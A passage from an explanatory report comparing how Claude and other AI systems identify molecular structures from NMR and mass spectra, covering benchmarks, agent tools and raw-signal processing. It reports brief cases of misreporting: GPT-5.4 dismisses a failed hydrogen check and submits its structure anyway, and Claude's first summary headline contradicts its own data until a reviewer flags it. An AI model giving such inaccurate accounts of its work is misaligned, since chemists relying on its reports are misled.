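| Spectrum and precursors five steps back | 47.1% | 68.4% |
| Immediate precursors only | shown only in a graph | 86.4% |
| Precursors five steps back only | shown only in a graph | 4.9% |

Immediate precursors raised first-answer accuracy by 46.5 percentage points. But with 15 answers allowed, immediate precursors alone beat the spectrum alone by 26 points, and adding the spectrum raised accuracy from 86.4% to 95.4%. The spectrum helped far more when the precursors were distant. Precursors five steps back were usually small fragments of the target, and a model given only those precursors almost never found the answer.

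A spectrum still helps when a precursor closely resembles the target, because it can show that the molecule changed. Hu and colleagues used Tanimoto similarity to measure how closely the most similar precursor resembled the target. The precursor-only model did best at similarities of 0.80 to 0.85, where it found 81.6% of targets within 15 answers. Above 0.95, it found only 45.5%. In that higher range, 31.0% of its predictions were exact copies of a precursor, and another 43.6% were closer to a precursor than to the target. Adding the spectrum reduced these shares to 4.8% and 7.4%.

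The copying is partly an artifact of the dataset. In 78.2% of the cases above 0.95, the most similar precursor differed from the target only in its salt form or counterion, the charged partner that balances an ionic compound. A chemist would usually regard the two as the same molecule. Between 0.90 and 0.95, the difference is more often real. In 54.9% of those cases, the precursor and target differed by one or more CH₂ units, and a model could not tell from the precursor whether to add or remove any.

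In Anthropic's test, the formula gives some protection against copying the starting material, because an unchanged copy would have the wrong formula unless the reaction had only rearranged the atoms. But an answer with the right change in the wrong place would still have the right formula.

### How far the Stanford result applies to Claude

The Stanford study and Anthropic's test differ in several ways, and a comparison is easier with NMR-Solver alongside, since Jin and colleagues also tested it with and without the reactants:

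| | Anthropic's denser targets | Stanford, 2026 | NMR-Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test molecules | 7 | about 201,000 | about 450 |
| Spectra | measured | simulated | measured |
| Formula given | yes | no | yes |
| Hint | a starting material | computer-generated precursors | reactants from the published reaction |
| First answer right without hint | not reported | 38.9% | 52.9% |
| First answer right with hint | not reported | 85.4% | 60.2% |

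The hint added 46.5 points in the Stanford study and 7.3 in the NMR-Solver test. One likely reason for the difference is that the Stanford network could learn what reactions do. The same program generated the precursors for training and testing, so the network could learn to reverse the program's disconnections. Those computer-generated reactions also always gave the intended product, which real reactions often don't.

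NMR-Solver uses reactants more crudely. It searches a database of about 106 million molecules for those whose predicted spectra resemble the measured one, cuts them into fragments and recombines the fragments into new candidates. If given the reactants, it adds their fragments to the pool, but it doesn't account for how the reactants would combine.

Claude presumably has such knowledge from the reactions in its training text, so it may gain more from a hint than NMR-Solver does. But Claude already had the formula, which provides some of the information behind the Stanford gain. For example, the spectrum-only model found silicon-containing targets within 15 answers only 44.1% of the time, and adding immediate precursors that contained silicon raised this to 92.2%. Claude already knew from the formula which of its compounds contained silicon. In *DiffNMR* (2025), which introduces another elucidation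 model, adding the formula alone raised first-answer accuracy from 58.8% to 68.3% for molecules with up to 15 non-hydrogen atoms.

The Stanford figures can't be used to estimate how many of the seven denser targets Claude would have solved without the hint. But they show that a high score with immediate precursors can come largely from the precursors, so a control without the spectrum is important.

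The Stanford network was also tested with bad hints. When the precursors were almost unrelated to the target (similarity below 0.05), its accuracy within 15 answers was only 2.8 points lower than the spectrum-only model's. It had been trained on precursors of widely varying relevance and had learned to fall back on the spectrum. Nobody has published a similar test of Claude, which might be slower to discard a wrong starting material, for example if a chemist had mixed up two flasks.

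### Why the hint is still realistic

A chemist who runs a reaction almost always knows what went into the flask. *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* (2026) describes chemists as combining spectra with prior knowledge, such as a molecular formula or a synthetic route, and Hu and colleagues make the same point to justify their study. Withholding the starting material would better isolate the ability to read spectra, but it would make the test less like laboratory work.

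Kamber's test was in one respect harder than the everyday task, because a chemist normally also knows the reagents and conditions and has a particular product in mind, and Claude had none of this information. The eight simpler problems correspond to identifying the product of an unspecified reaction, which is the less common situation.

The hint is unrealistic for compounds that nobody made on purpose, such as a molecule extracted from a plant or an unidentified contaminant. Only the eight simpler problems are relevant to these compounds, and those problems involved small synthetic molecules.

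### Which everyday tasks the result supports

Kamber says Claude can now handle four tasks: confirming the product of a known reaction, ruling out a regioisomer, checking an assignment, and deciding which compounds need 2D experiments. The results on the 15 problems support some of these claims better than others.

The results best support using Claude to confirm a product. If Claude arrives at the expected structure without being told what to expect, that is better evidence than if it agrees with a structure the chemist has suggested. The evidence is weaker when the starting material makes the expected product the obvious guess. The test also included no failed reactions. All 15 targets were compounds that chemists had isolated, characterized and published, so the results don't show how often Claude would propose the expected product when the reaction had made something else.

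Elucidation would help most in such cases. Jin and colleagues describe an attempt to convert an alcohol into a sulfonate ester that gave a by-product with no aromatic hydrogens. The chemists considered a product with chlorine in place of the OH group, but it would have had one hydrogen too many. They also considered an eight-membered ring, but HRMS found no matching mass. NMR-Solver proposed a compound with two chlorines, which the chemists hadn't thought of even though they knew their starting material. HRMS then confirmed the proposed compound's formula.

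The results partly support the claim that Claude can rule out a regioisomer, because a correct first answer means it ranked the right isomer above the alternatives. The strength of that support depends on the full ranking, which is unreported, and on how similar the alternatives' spectra were. A direct test would give Claude the spectra of both isomers and count how often it told them apart.

Like the shift scores, the elucidation test offers little evidence on checking assignments, since Kamber scored only the final structure.

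Deciding which compounds need 2D data requires a way to tell when the model's answer is uncertain, and Kamber reports no measure of confidence. Disagreement between repeated attempts might work as one. It would have flagged the three denser targets that had a failed attempt, but 15 compounds are too few to show how often all three attempts agree on a wrong answer.

### What 1D spectra can't settle

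Some isomers have 1D spectra so similar that even a skilled chemist can't reliably tell them apart. Often the chemist still needs to know which pieces are attached to each other, and an HMBC experiment can show this. Chemists at one laboratory had failed to identify a compound for so long that they put the project on hold. NMR-Solver proposed a structure from the same 1D data, but the chemists ran HMBC, HSQC and HRMS before accepting it. In another case, the program picked the right one of two regioisomers from 1D data alone, so similar isomers don't always require 2D experiments.

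Published structures can also be wrong. Jin and colleagues reanalysed two that other chemists had already corrected, and the corrected versions matched the measured spectra much better than the originals. Kamber's scoring treats the published structure as the right answer, so if one of the 15 were wrong, Claude would lose credit for finding the true one.

Stereochemistry is the largest omission. Mirror-image molecules give identical spectra in an ordinary solvent, so Kamber had good reason not to ask for absolute configuration. But leaving out all stereochemistry also removed questions that 1D data can often answer, such as whether a double bond is cis or trans. The omission is substantial for the spirocyclic ketones, because the aim of *Enantioselective Michael Spirocyclization of Palladium Enolates* was to make mainly one of the possible spatial arrangements, and Claude could get full credit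 without saying which one.

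## Outside tests of language models on structure elucidation

In July 2026 Irina Espejo Morales, Damon Hinz and colleagues at Polymathic AI, New York University and the Flatiron Institute published *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem*, which reports a test that included Opus 4.7. Given raw instrument files and a molecular formula, the model got its first answer right for 55.6% of a set of teaching compounds, 24.4% of 15 small molecules and 6.9% of 34 drug-like molecules. It had done far better in Anthropic's own test, where 42 of 45 attempts succeeded.

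The study focused on an agent the researchers had built, meaning a language model that works through a task in steps and calls software tools along the way. They compared it with two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. Both worked in a sealed environment with the programming language Python and no internet access. They received the same files as the new agent and similar instructions, but none of its NMR tools, so they had to write their own code to turn the raw signal into peaks.

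The teaching compounds come from a collection of 247 small molecules with clean spectra. Graduate students had already attempted the 15 small molecules for an earlier study, which provides a human score. (That set originally had 16, but one sample had degraded.) The drug-like molecules come from the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca, and their spectra include the noise and impurities of ordinary laboratory work. The table gives the percentage of molecules for which the first answer was right:

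| System | Teaching compounds | 15 small molecules | 34 drug-like molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent with Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 71.1 | 20.6 |
| New agent with GPT-5.4 | 80.4 | 66.7 | 7.8 |
| New agent with Qwen3.5-122b | 55.0 | 35.6 | 2.0 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 62.3 | 40.0 | 12.7 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 55.6 | 24.4 | 6.9 |
| Graduate students | – | 66.7 | – |

Kimi K2.6, a model anyone can download, did best in the new agent. It beat the students by less than one molecule out of 15. If a correct second-ranked answer also counts, the students lead by 82% to 76%. The students apparently also had infrared spectra, which the agents lacked.

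### How the agent works

Ordinary software first removes any information in the files that could identify the compound, converts the raw signal to a spectrum, finds the peaks and measures the area under each hydrogen peak. It puts the results in what the researchers call an evidence table, which lists peak positions, areas and the solvent peak that sets the scale. The filtering at this stage is deliberately rough, and the language model can discard peaks that look like noise, rescale the areas or choose another reference peak.

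The model then builds an environment table listing the functional groups that could produce each peak. It has reference tables of typical shifts and written advice on how chemists approach such problems, but no worked examples. It assembles whole structures from the environment table, using splitting patterns and coupling constants to decide which pieces are neighbours, and returns up to ten candidates.

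Four checks help the agent decide when to stop:

- **Formula.** The candidate must contain exactly the atoms in the given formula.
- **Unsaturation.** The number of rings and multiple bonds in the evidence table must equal the number calculated from the formula.
- **Hydrogen count.** The peak areas must account for the hydrogens in the formula to within one, with a further allowance for every nitrogen, oxygen and sulfur atom, since hydrogens on those atoms may not show up.
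- **Environments.** The number of distinct hydrogen and carbon signals should match the number expected from the candidate's symmetry.

The last check can tell similar isomers apart. Anthraquinone and phenanthrenequinone are both C₁₄H₈O₂, with three fused rings and two carbonyl groups. Anthraquinone is so symmetrical that its 14 carbons give only four signals, while those of phenanthrenequinone give seven.

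The hydrogen check is looser. Paracetamol has nine hydrogens and three nitrogen or oxygen atoms, so a spectrum showing only five of the hydrogens would apparently pass.

None of the checks compares a candidate's expected shifts with the measured ones. Two of paracetamol's isomers, methyl 4-aminobenzoate and 4-aminophenyl acetate, have the same numbers of hydrogen and carbon signals, so either could pass all four checks on the other's spectrum. To tell them apart, the language model has to use its own knowledge of where the CH₃ peak should be. ACD/Structure Elucidator and NMR-Solver use predicted spectra to distinguish between candidates, so adding a shift predictor to the agent seems an obvious improvement.

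### How much of the gain comes from the tools

Espejo Morales and colleagues conclude that the agent's advantage comes partly from its tools, because the general coding agents "consistently" did worse. The results support a weaker version of this conclusion, because the team never ran the same model with and without the tools. In every comparison between the new agent and a coding agent, the two also used different models.

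The closest comparison is between GPT-5.4 with the tools and GPT-5.5 without them. Although GPT-5.4 is the older model, it led by 18 points on the teaching compounds and 27 on the small molecules, which is good evidence that the tools help on simpler problems. On the drug-like molecules, GPT-5.5 did better, scoring 12.7% against 7.8% for GPT-5.4. Codex also beat the new agent on all three sets when the agent ran on Qwen3.5-122b.

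Changing the model inside the agent made at least as much difference. With the same tools, switching from Qwen3.5-122b to Kimi K2.6 raised the score by 26 points on the teaching compounds, 36 on the small molecules and 19 on the drug-like ones. A weak model with good tools can therefore score lower than a strong model without them. The study can't show how well Opus 4.7 would do inside the agent, the most important comparison for judging Claude.

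Kimi K2.6, the better model, was also slower, averaging 66 minutes on each drug-like molecule compared with 14 for GPT-5.4. Nearly all of that time went to the language model's reasoning. That may be acceptable for a compound that has puzzled a chemist for days, but it is too slow for a routine check on every reaction.

Google DeepMind found that tools had a much larger effect on a related task, identifying molecules from tandem mass spectra, which record the masses of the fragments a molecule breaks into. *Google научила ИИ определять молекулы по масс-спектрам с точностью 97%* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes the company's test of Gemini models on 100 known compounds. With mass-spectrometry tools and access to chemical databases, the models identified the compound in about 97% of attempts. Without the tools or the internet, no model got above 4%, and internet access alone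 did not help.

The Gemini result largely concerns looking compounds up correctly. In one demonstration, the agent reduced 1,761 peaks to 19, took 845 possible isomers from the public database PubChem and compared them with the fragments. For a compound in no database, the agent can suggest a formula and interpret some fragments, but a chemist still has to establish the structure. Anthropic and Polymathic AI both tested the harder task of having the model write the structure itself.

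### Claude's "single run"

According to the study, limited resources allowed only one run of Claude Code, compared with three of Codex. But Claude Code probably had three runs too, because its published scores can't come from one. Its published score on the 15 molecules is 24.4%, whereas a single run could score 3 out of 15 (20%) or 4 out of 15 (26.7%) but nothing in between. Three runs with 3, 4 and 4 right answers would give both that average (11 out of 45) and the published spread of 3.8 points. For the drug-like molecules, three runs with 1, 2 and 4 right answers out of 34 would give the published average of 6.9% and spread of 4.5 points.

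On the teaching compounds the spread is large, at 29.5 points around an average of 55.6%. Three runs could produce those figures if, for example, two scored about 73% and the other about 22%.

One run may have gone wrong by returning no answer for most of the compounds. Espejo Morales and colleagues also measured each answer's Tanimoto similarity to the true structure. A wrong structure usually has some similarity to the true one, so a run that only made more mistakes would lose proportionally less similarity than accuracy. But Claude's similarity scores vary in the same proportion as its accuracy (0.34 around an average of 0.63), which missing answers would explain.

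If so, when Opus 4.7 finished the job, its score on the teaching compounds was closer to 73% than to 56%, and higher than Codex's. This is an inference, because the study doesn't explain the spread. The new agent also had unfinished tasks, but its score seems to exclude them. It completed 236 of the 247 teaching problems, and counting the other 11 as failures would lower its score with Kimi K2.6 from 81% to about 77%.

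None of this rescues Claude's results on the other two sets. The runs there were fairly consistent, and consistently poor.

### Where the agent went wrong

The researchers published excerpts from the new agent's reasoning, which show several kinds of failure. They published none for Claude Code, so these excerpts are only indirect evidence about Opus 4.7.

In one failure, the error arose in the peak-finding software, before the data reached the language models. The compound was *meta*-chloroperoxybenzoic acid, a common laboratory oxidizing agent with seven carbons. The software missed most of its carbon peaks, including the carbonyl peak near 167 ppm, and reported only two, one of them spurious. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 both proposed a benzaldehyde with a chlorine and two OH groups, which has the same formula. GPT-5.4's candidate failed the hydrogen check, but the model attributed the mismatch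 to water and solvent in the sample and submitted the structure anyway.

In another case, GPT-5.4 settled early on the wrong family of ring systems for a compound with the formula C₁₅H₁₄N₂O₂. When the peaks didn't fit, it considered whether one might be an impurity and kept adding pieces to the wrong core to make up the missing carbons. According to Espejo Morales and colleagues, the agent often fixes on one region of chemistry and has difficulty switching to another. It can also enter long loops of reasoning, much as Anthropic reported for Opus 4.7 on its densest targets.

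Kimi K2.6's failure on the anti-inflammatory drug fenbufen was narrower. The model correctly found a benzene ring with one attached group, another with two groups opposite each other, a chain of two CH₂ groups, a ketone and a carboxylic acid. But it attached the acid to a ring instead of to the end of the chain, and the correct structure was its second choice. The acid's carbon peak, at 174 ppm, was enough to tell the two positions apart, because acids on a chain usually appear at about 174 to 180 ppm and acids on an aromatic ring at about 167 to 172. The model used a single range of 170 to 175 ppm for both.

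A shift predictor might have caught the fenbufen error, since both candidates were already on the list. It would have helped less with the oxidizing agent, where the decisive peak was missing from the data.

### Why the scores can't be set beside Anthropic's

The most important difference is probably the form of the data. Kamber gave Claude peak lists copied from published papers. Before publishing such a list, a chemist removes the noise, solvent and impurities, counts the hydrogens under each peak and describes the splitting. Espejo Morales and colleagues avoided published lists because, they argued, these vary with the person who wrote them and don't reflect real laboratory conditions.

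Their spectrum of diltiazem, a heart drug, shows how much cleaning a spectrum can need. The formula has 22 carbons, but the automatic processing found 29 carbon peaks. Several near 40 ppm came from the solvent, DMSO, and others may have come from the drug itself. The agent had to work out where each peak came from before it could start determining the structure. Claude Code had to do the same after writing its own processing software.

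The tests also differ in several other ways:

| | Anthropic | Polymathic AI and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spectra | published peak lists | raw instrument files |
| Starting material | given for 7 of 15 targets | never given |
| Stereochemistry | ignored | had to be right |
| Answers allowed | up to three, scoring rule unclear | first answer for the main score |
| Molecules | 15 recently published compounds | teaching compounds, known chemicals and drug-like molecules |

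Knowing the starting materials can help a great deal, as it did in the Stanford study by Hu and colleagues. But Claude solved Anthropic's eight simpler targets on every attempt without that information, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Under the strict rule on stereochemistry, an answer with every bond in the right place scores zero if one centre has the wrong arrangement in space. Espejo Morales and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that special solvents can be used to tell mirror images apart and that other stereoisomers have different spectra. But the agents had no data from such solvents, so for some molecules they could only guess.

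*A large-scale foundation model enables simulation-to-real adaptation* (2026) illustrates how much such a rule can matter. When its model, UltraNMR, searched a library for the molecule behind a spectrum, the top match was right 15.5% of the time with stereochemistry required and 43.2% without. The effect on Claude's scores is likely to be smaller, because many simple teaching compounds and several of the 15 small molecules have no stereochemistry to get wrong. The rule could have lowered scores most on the drug-like set, which includes diltiazem with its two stereocentres.

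Claude Code's scores rose only to 63.7%, 33.3% and 7.8% when any of five answers could count, which was not enough to close the gap.

The choice of molecules in the outside test may even have favoured the models, because it included well-known chemicals and medicines, whereas Anthropic used new compounds. A model that recognizes C₂₂H₂₆N₂O₄S as the formula of diltiazem can make a good guess at the structure before using any of the peaks. The researchers cut off internet access, but they couldn't remove what a model had learned in training.

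Opus 4.7 therefore most likely failed on so many teaching compounds because it had to work from raw data, since the compounds are at least as simple as Anthropic's easier targets. Giving Opus 4.7 the peak lists that the new agent received would test this directly. If its score rose sharply, signal processing was the obstacle. If not, Anthropic's targets were probably easier than they look, or the published lists contained more help than chemists realize.

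### MolQuest: asking for the evidence

MolQuest, a benchmark that Han and colleagues at Alibaba published in March 2026, is closer to Anthropic's test in that its data come from the supporting information of published papers, so the models don't have to process raw signals. Its 530 molecules weigh between 150 and 500 daltons, a range that includes many ordinary drugs.

In the main version, the model starts with almost no information and has to request evidence. It can use 14 simulated instruments, including ones for the molecular formula, hydrogen and carbon NMR, infrared spectra and melting point. Each request returns the published data for that molecule and adds a simulated cost. The model decides when it has enough evidence, then submits one structure and a confidence between 0 and 100%. In a second version, the model gets all the data at once.

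| Model | Right when requesting evidence (%) | Right when given everything (%) | Answers with the correct formula, when requesting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.5 | 51.1 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.3 | 52.1 | 93.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.7 | 28.5 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.1 | 30.2 | 71.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.1 | 17.6 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3 Max | 15.3 | 4.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.7 | 7.4 | 35.5 |
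| Kimi K2 Thinking | 11.3 | 20.6 | 49.1 |

The two Gemini 3 models' scores on the 530 problems are too close to tell which is better, but their lead over the other models is far too large to be due to chance. Han and colleagues suggest that Google trained them on more paired chemical and spectral data, though they have no direct evidence for this.

The leading models scored about the same when they had to request the evidence. Qwen3 Max's score tripled, perhaps because smaller steps made the problem more manageable, while Kimi K2 Thinking's nearly halved. Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5.2 made the fewest requests, under four on average, and often submitted a structure before they had enough NMR data. DeepSeek V3.1 made the most requests, nearly six, but it kept requesting data it couldn't use and got only 7.4% right.

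The last column of the table helps to explain why tools matter. Nearly four in ten of Claude Opus 4.5's answers had the wrong molecular formula, an error that a chemist could spot by counting atoms and that simple software always catches. The Polymathic agent's formula check would have rejected all of these answers. The check doesn't supply the right structure, but a rejection prompts the model to keep looking.

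Claude Opus 4.5 did best on a different measure, calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model gives 80% confidence for a group of answers and 60% of them are right, its error for that group is 20 points. When given all the data, Claude Opus 4.5 had a typical error of 15 points, the lowest of the 12 models. The error rose to 25 points when it had to request the evidence. Kamber suggests that Claude can pick out the compounds that need 2D experiments. An error of 15 to 25 points is small enough for rough sorting but too large to justify skipping an experiment that matters.

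Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28.5% of MolQuest's problems when given all the data, while Opus 4.7 solved all eight of Anthropic's simpler targets. These results don't contradict each other, since Opus 4.7 is a later model. Either Claude improved greatly between the two versions, or those eight targets were easier than the average MolQuest problem, or both. Running Opus 4.7 on MolQuest's 530 problems would help to separate these explanations.

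Opus 4.7 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. Kamber used Claude Opus 5 in the August follow-up, but only on the raw files of one routine sample, which tests data processing more than the ability to solve unknown structures.

### Choosing among candidates

Priessner, Lewis and colleagues (2026), at AstraZeneca and the University of Cambridge, had earlier given language models an easier task in *Enhancing Molecular Structure Elucidation with Reasoning-Capable LLMs*. The models, which dated from late 2024 and early 2025 and included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, only had to re-rank candidate structures. Other software had already generated the candidates and ranked them by how well their predicted HSQC maps fitted the measured one.

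The set had 34 molecules, apparently the same ones that Polymathic AI used later. With measured spectra, the HSQC ranking alone put the right structure first for 10 of the 34, and the language models raised this to between 20 and 23. The published percentages, 71 to 85%, are higher than these counts out of 34 would give because they exclude some molecules. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 22 right answers are reported as 84.6%, which is 22 out of 26.

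These older models therefore got about two-thirds of the drug-like molecules right, whereas the best agent in July 2026 got a fifth. The earlier test was easier because it gave the models 2D data and a shortlist to choose from, while the later one required them to produce the structure from 1D data. For large molecules, finding the right candidate seems much harder than recognizing it.

Priessner and colleagues also checked whether repeated answers agree by running DeepSeek-R1 six times on each of five molecules. For three molecules, the right structure had the same rank every time, but for two of those three it was never first. For one of those two, DeepSeek-R1 chose the right structure every time when it worked from the numbers alone, because that structure had the smallest HSQC error. When the researchers added another model's written description of the candidates, it switched to a wrong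 structure that sounded more plausible. Five molecules are very few, but the result suggests that a chemist who asks Claude three times and trusts the majority could still get the wrong structure.

### Models trained on spectra

The main alternative to a general language model is a smaller network trained only to predict structures from spectra. Almost all such networks learn mainly from simulated spectra, because measured ones are scarce.

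*Atomic Diffusion Models for Small Molecule Structure Elucidation from NMR Spectra* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes ChefNMR, a diffusion model from Princeton University and the California Institute of Technology. Many image generators use the same kind of network. ChefNMR starts with the atoms of the formula at random positions in space and uses the spectrum to move them step by step towards a plausible three-dimensional molecule. Ordinary software then determines which atoms are bonded.

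ChefNMR's first answer was right more than 80% of the time on simulated spectra of molecules from chemical patents, but 56% of the time on measured spectra of the teaching compounds, even with stereochemistry ignored. The Polymathic agent reached about 81% on nearly the same set under the stricter rule, without training on spectra.

Measured data can reverse that order. Espejo Morales and colleagues list published results for a model by Marvin Alberts, a co-author of their study, and others. The model, which used infrared spectra as well as NMR, solved 50% of the teaching compounds when trained only on simulations. After further training on some of the real spectra of those compounds, it solved 69% of the rest, and another 33,000 measured examples raised this to 96%. The version they list for the drug-like molecules solved only 15%, so a high score on one kind of molecule is weak evidence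 of a high score on another.

Technology Networks' *AI Evaluates Chemical Spectra in Minutes* describes SECS, a system from the University of Jena and its partners that starts from candidate molecules and repeatedly adds or removes atoms and bonds, keeping changes that improve the fit to the spectra. The article reports that SECS ranked the right structure first in more than 80% of cases on a benchmark with several types of spectra. In *Teaching a machine to read raw spectroscopic data*, its developers say they tried to make simulated spectra more realistic by adding noise, distortion and impurities, but that the biggest improvement came from training on their own measured spectra.

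Xue and colleagues trained MACROS on over 100 million simulated and 1.6 million measured examples. The system drafts structures, predicts their spectra, and uses the best-fitting drafts as hints for another round. After extra training on the relevant class of compound, it solved 54% of a set of natural products and 69% of a set of metabolites. Without extra training, it solved 44% of a set of 450 products of published reactions when it was also given the reactants. This last test is the closest of the group to Anthropic's denser targets.

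### Chemists working with these systems

Xue and colleagues also ran a small study with three spectroscopists. Each worked through a set of spectra alone, then did the same set again four weeks later with help from MACROS. The average time per molecule fell from about an hour to about ten minutes, and the similarity of their answers to the true structures rose from 0.102 to 0.807.

The experts' low starting score of 0.102 is hard to believe. In the Stanford data, Hu and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.16 between a molecule and the small fragments that a chemist might start from five steps earlier. Experts who score below that have identified almost nothing, which suggests that the task was unnaturally hard or that unanswered problems counted as zero. The speed gain is more believable, although some of it could come from seeing the spectra a second time.

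Chemists attempted 20 difficult NMR problems, and SECS did about as well as they did. Adrian Mirza, the study's first author, told Technology Networks that SECS "can provide a highly useful second opinion" but is not a replacement for human expertise. His colleague Kevin Jablonka said that when the proposed structures differ substantially from the one the chemist expected, it may be worth taking a closer look. Both were talking about SECS rather than Claude, but a chemist could use Claude's answers in the same way.

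## Processing one sample's raw instrument files

Opus 4.7 did poorly in July 2026 when it had to work from raw instrument files. In a follow-up published on 18 August, Kamber tested the processing step alone, using the newer Claude Opus 5 and a single sample that a contract laboratory had measured as a routine quality check. Kamber gave Claude the raw files in Claude Science, Anthropic's app for scientific analysis, with the NMR data in one session and the LC-MS data in another running at the same time. Kamber then compared Claude's results with the laboratory's own processing of the same measurements, as recorded in the software's activity log and the laboratory's report.

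The prompts were one to three short sentences long. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), the post that accompanied the write-up, includes the two opening prompts. The NMR prompt contained a list of processing steps and a request for a table of shifts, multiplicities, coupling constants and integrals. The LC-MS prompt was a request for chromatograms, mass spectra and summary figures. Neither included a structure or a question about whether the sample was the intended compound, so the test covered processing and basic interpretation, not identifying a molecule.

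### From raw signal to spectrum

After a radio pulse, the hydrogen nuclei give off a faint signal that soon fades. Each group of equivalent hydrogens oscillates at its own frequency, and the instrument records the sum of all the oscillations. This record is the free induction decay (FID). For one group it has the form

*s*(*t*) = *A* e^(−*t*/*T*) cos(2π*ft*)

where *A* is proportional to the number of hydrogens, *f* is the frequency and *T* is how long the signal takes to fade to about 37% of its starting strength.

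The Fourier transform calculates how much of each frequency the FID contains. It turns the oscillation into a peak at *f*, with an area proportional to *A* and a width of 1/(π*T*) hertz at half its height. The peak is about 1 hertz wide when *T* is 0.3 seconds and about 32 hertz wide when *T* is 0.01 seconds.

Before the transform, chemists usually multiply the FID by a curve that falls with time (apodization). The tail of the FID is mostly noise, so shrinking it makes the spectrum less noisy but slightly widens the peaks. They also add zeros to the end of the FID (zero filling), which puts the points of the spectrum closer together.

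The transformed peaks are usually lopsided, with part of each dipping below the baseline, because the recording doesn't start at the top of every oscillation. Phasing corrects this by rotating the signal through an angle. The zero-order angle is the same for all peaks, and the first-order angle changes steadily across the spectrum. UNM's *Processing in TopSpin 3.X* (2025), a training guide to software from the instrument maker Bruker, compares manual phasing to a seesaw. The user makes the largest peak the pivot, adjusts the zero-order angle until that peak is upright, then adjusts the first-order angle to correct the peaks farthest away.

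A raised or sloping baseline adds false area to the peaks, so the software fits a smooth curve to the empty stretches and subtracts it. The chemist then sets the ppm scale by assigning a reference peak its known value. In DMSO, the reference is often the peak at 2.50 ppm from the solvent's few remaining ordinary hydrogens. The last step is integration, which measures the area under each signal. These areas are relative, so the chemist scales them to a signal with a known number of hydrogens.

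Much of this is already automatic. According to UNM, one button in Bruker's software does the transform, an initial phase correction and the baseline correction. The user then calibrates the scale, picks the peaks and drags the cursor across each region to integrate it.

### What Claude made of the FID

The laboratory had recorded the hydrogen spectrum in DMSO on 31 July, adding together 32 scans. Claude received the FID and a header file with the instrument settings. It read from the header how long the instrument's digital filter had delayed the signal, then applied apodization and zero filling. It chose a zero-order phase of 61.6° and a first-order phase of zero. Without this correction, the centre of each peak would have been at only 48% of its proper height (cos 61.6° ≈ 0.48). Claude also checked the corrected baseline in fourteen windows without peaks and found it flat to within 0.15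 of a standard deviation.

Claude measured the splitting by fitting a curve to each line. It reported a coupling constant only if a pattern rebuilt from the fitted values reproduced every observed line. This cautious rule should stop the model from giving precise-looking couplings for a tangled multiplet.

The first answer took 23 minutes and 91 tool calls (steps where the model runs code or another program). It contained a processed spectrum and a table of 18 signals totaling 19.8 hydrogens. Where these signals could be matched to regions the laboratory's operator had integrated, the hydrogen counts agreed to within 0.08.

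The operator had marked 20 regions. Four weak ones, of 0.1 to 0.2 hydrogens each, were missing from Claude's table. Kamber doesn't say what produced them. They could be noise or solvent, but in a quality check they could also be impurities. If a signal of 0.1 hydrogens came from the CH₃ group of an impurity, the sample would contain about one impurity molecule for every 30 molecules of product.

Claude also flagged four broad single peaks, at 8.36, 7.76, 6.34 and 3.52 ppm. They were 12 to 33 hertz wide, so their signals faded within about 0.01 to 0.03 seconds. Claude suggested they came from hydrogens on nitrogen or oxygen and recommended a D₂O shake to confirm this.

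### The exchange test

Moser (2023), in *Exchangeable Protons in NMR*, explains that hydrogens on nitrogen and oxygen constantly swap, which can broaden their peaks and remove the expected splitting. A chemist could use a heavy-water test, called a D₂O shake, to confirm the OH and NH peaks of paracetamol. U of O NMR Facility's *Proton NMR Assignment Tools* (2007) shows menthol losing its OH peak after one drop of D₂O. Hydrogens on nitrogen also exchange, but more slowly. The facility's director adds that many chemists now run an HSQC experiment instead, because hydrogens not attached to carbon give no spot on its map.

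A drawback of heavy water is that it adds a large peak from HDO, water with one ordinary hydrogen and one deuterium. U of O NMR Facility (2014) describes adding trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) instead. The acid's hydrogen, which appears at about 15.6 ppm in DMSO, swaps with the sample's exchangeable hydrogens so fast that they all merge into a single peak. In a test on sucrose, the merged peak was at about 13 ppm, well away from the sugar's other signals.

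The contract laboratory had recorded a second spectrum three days after the first, on a different instrument, with both heavy water and deuterated TFA added to the sample. Kamber gave Claude the FID and told it only that the sample now contained these two additives. Claude worked out that the main solvent was still DMSO, partly from the solvent peak's five lines, which were 1.75 hertz apart. The remaining hydrogen in DMSO shares its carbon with two deuterium atoms. Each deuterium has three possible orientations, so the two split the peak into five lines with areas 1:2:3:2:1. Claude also set aside the HDO peak at 5.63 ppm, which made up 64% of the spectrum's total intensity.

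Claude's first comparison arrived 18 minutes after the prompt, under a headline saying that four exchangeable signals had gone. This was wrong. Claude Science has a background reviewer that, according to Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)*, flags untraceable numbers and figures that don't match their code. It found that the headline contradicted Claude's own comparison table, and that the table used an outdated set of rows. Claude then dropped the row-by-row matching, measured the same regions in both spectra, and corrected the count to two:

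| Flagged peak (ppm) | Claude's corrected reading (hydrogens) | Operator's reading (hydrogens) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.36 | region fell from 1.76 to 0.21 | region fell from 1.82 to 0.18 |
| 7.76 | still present, 0.63 | still present, 0.70 |
| 6.34 | region fell from 1.83 to 0.02 | 1.89 before, no region marked after |
| 3.52 | not comparable | not reported |

Anthropic's post says that only two of the four peaks had disappeared, but it is unknown whether the peak at 3.52 ppm did. In the first spectrum it overlapped the signal of leftover water at 3.32 ppm, so its areas before and after couldn't be compared. The peak at 7.76 ppm could still belong to a hydrogen on nitrogen that exchanges slowly.

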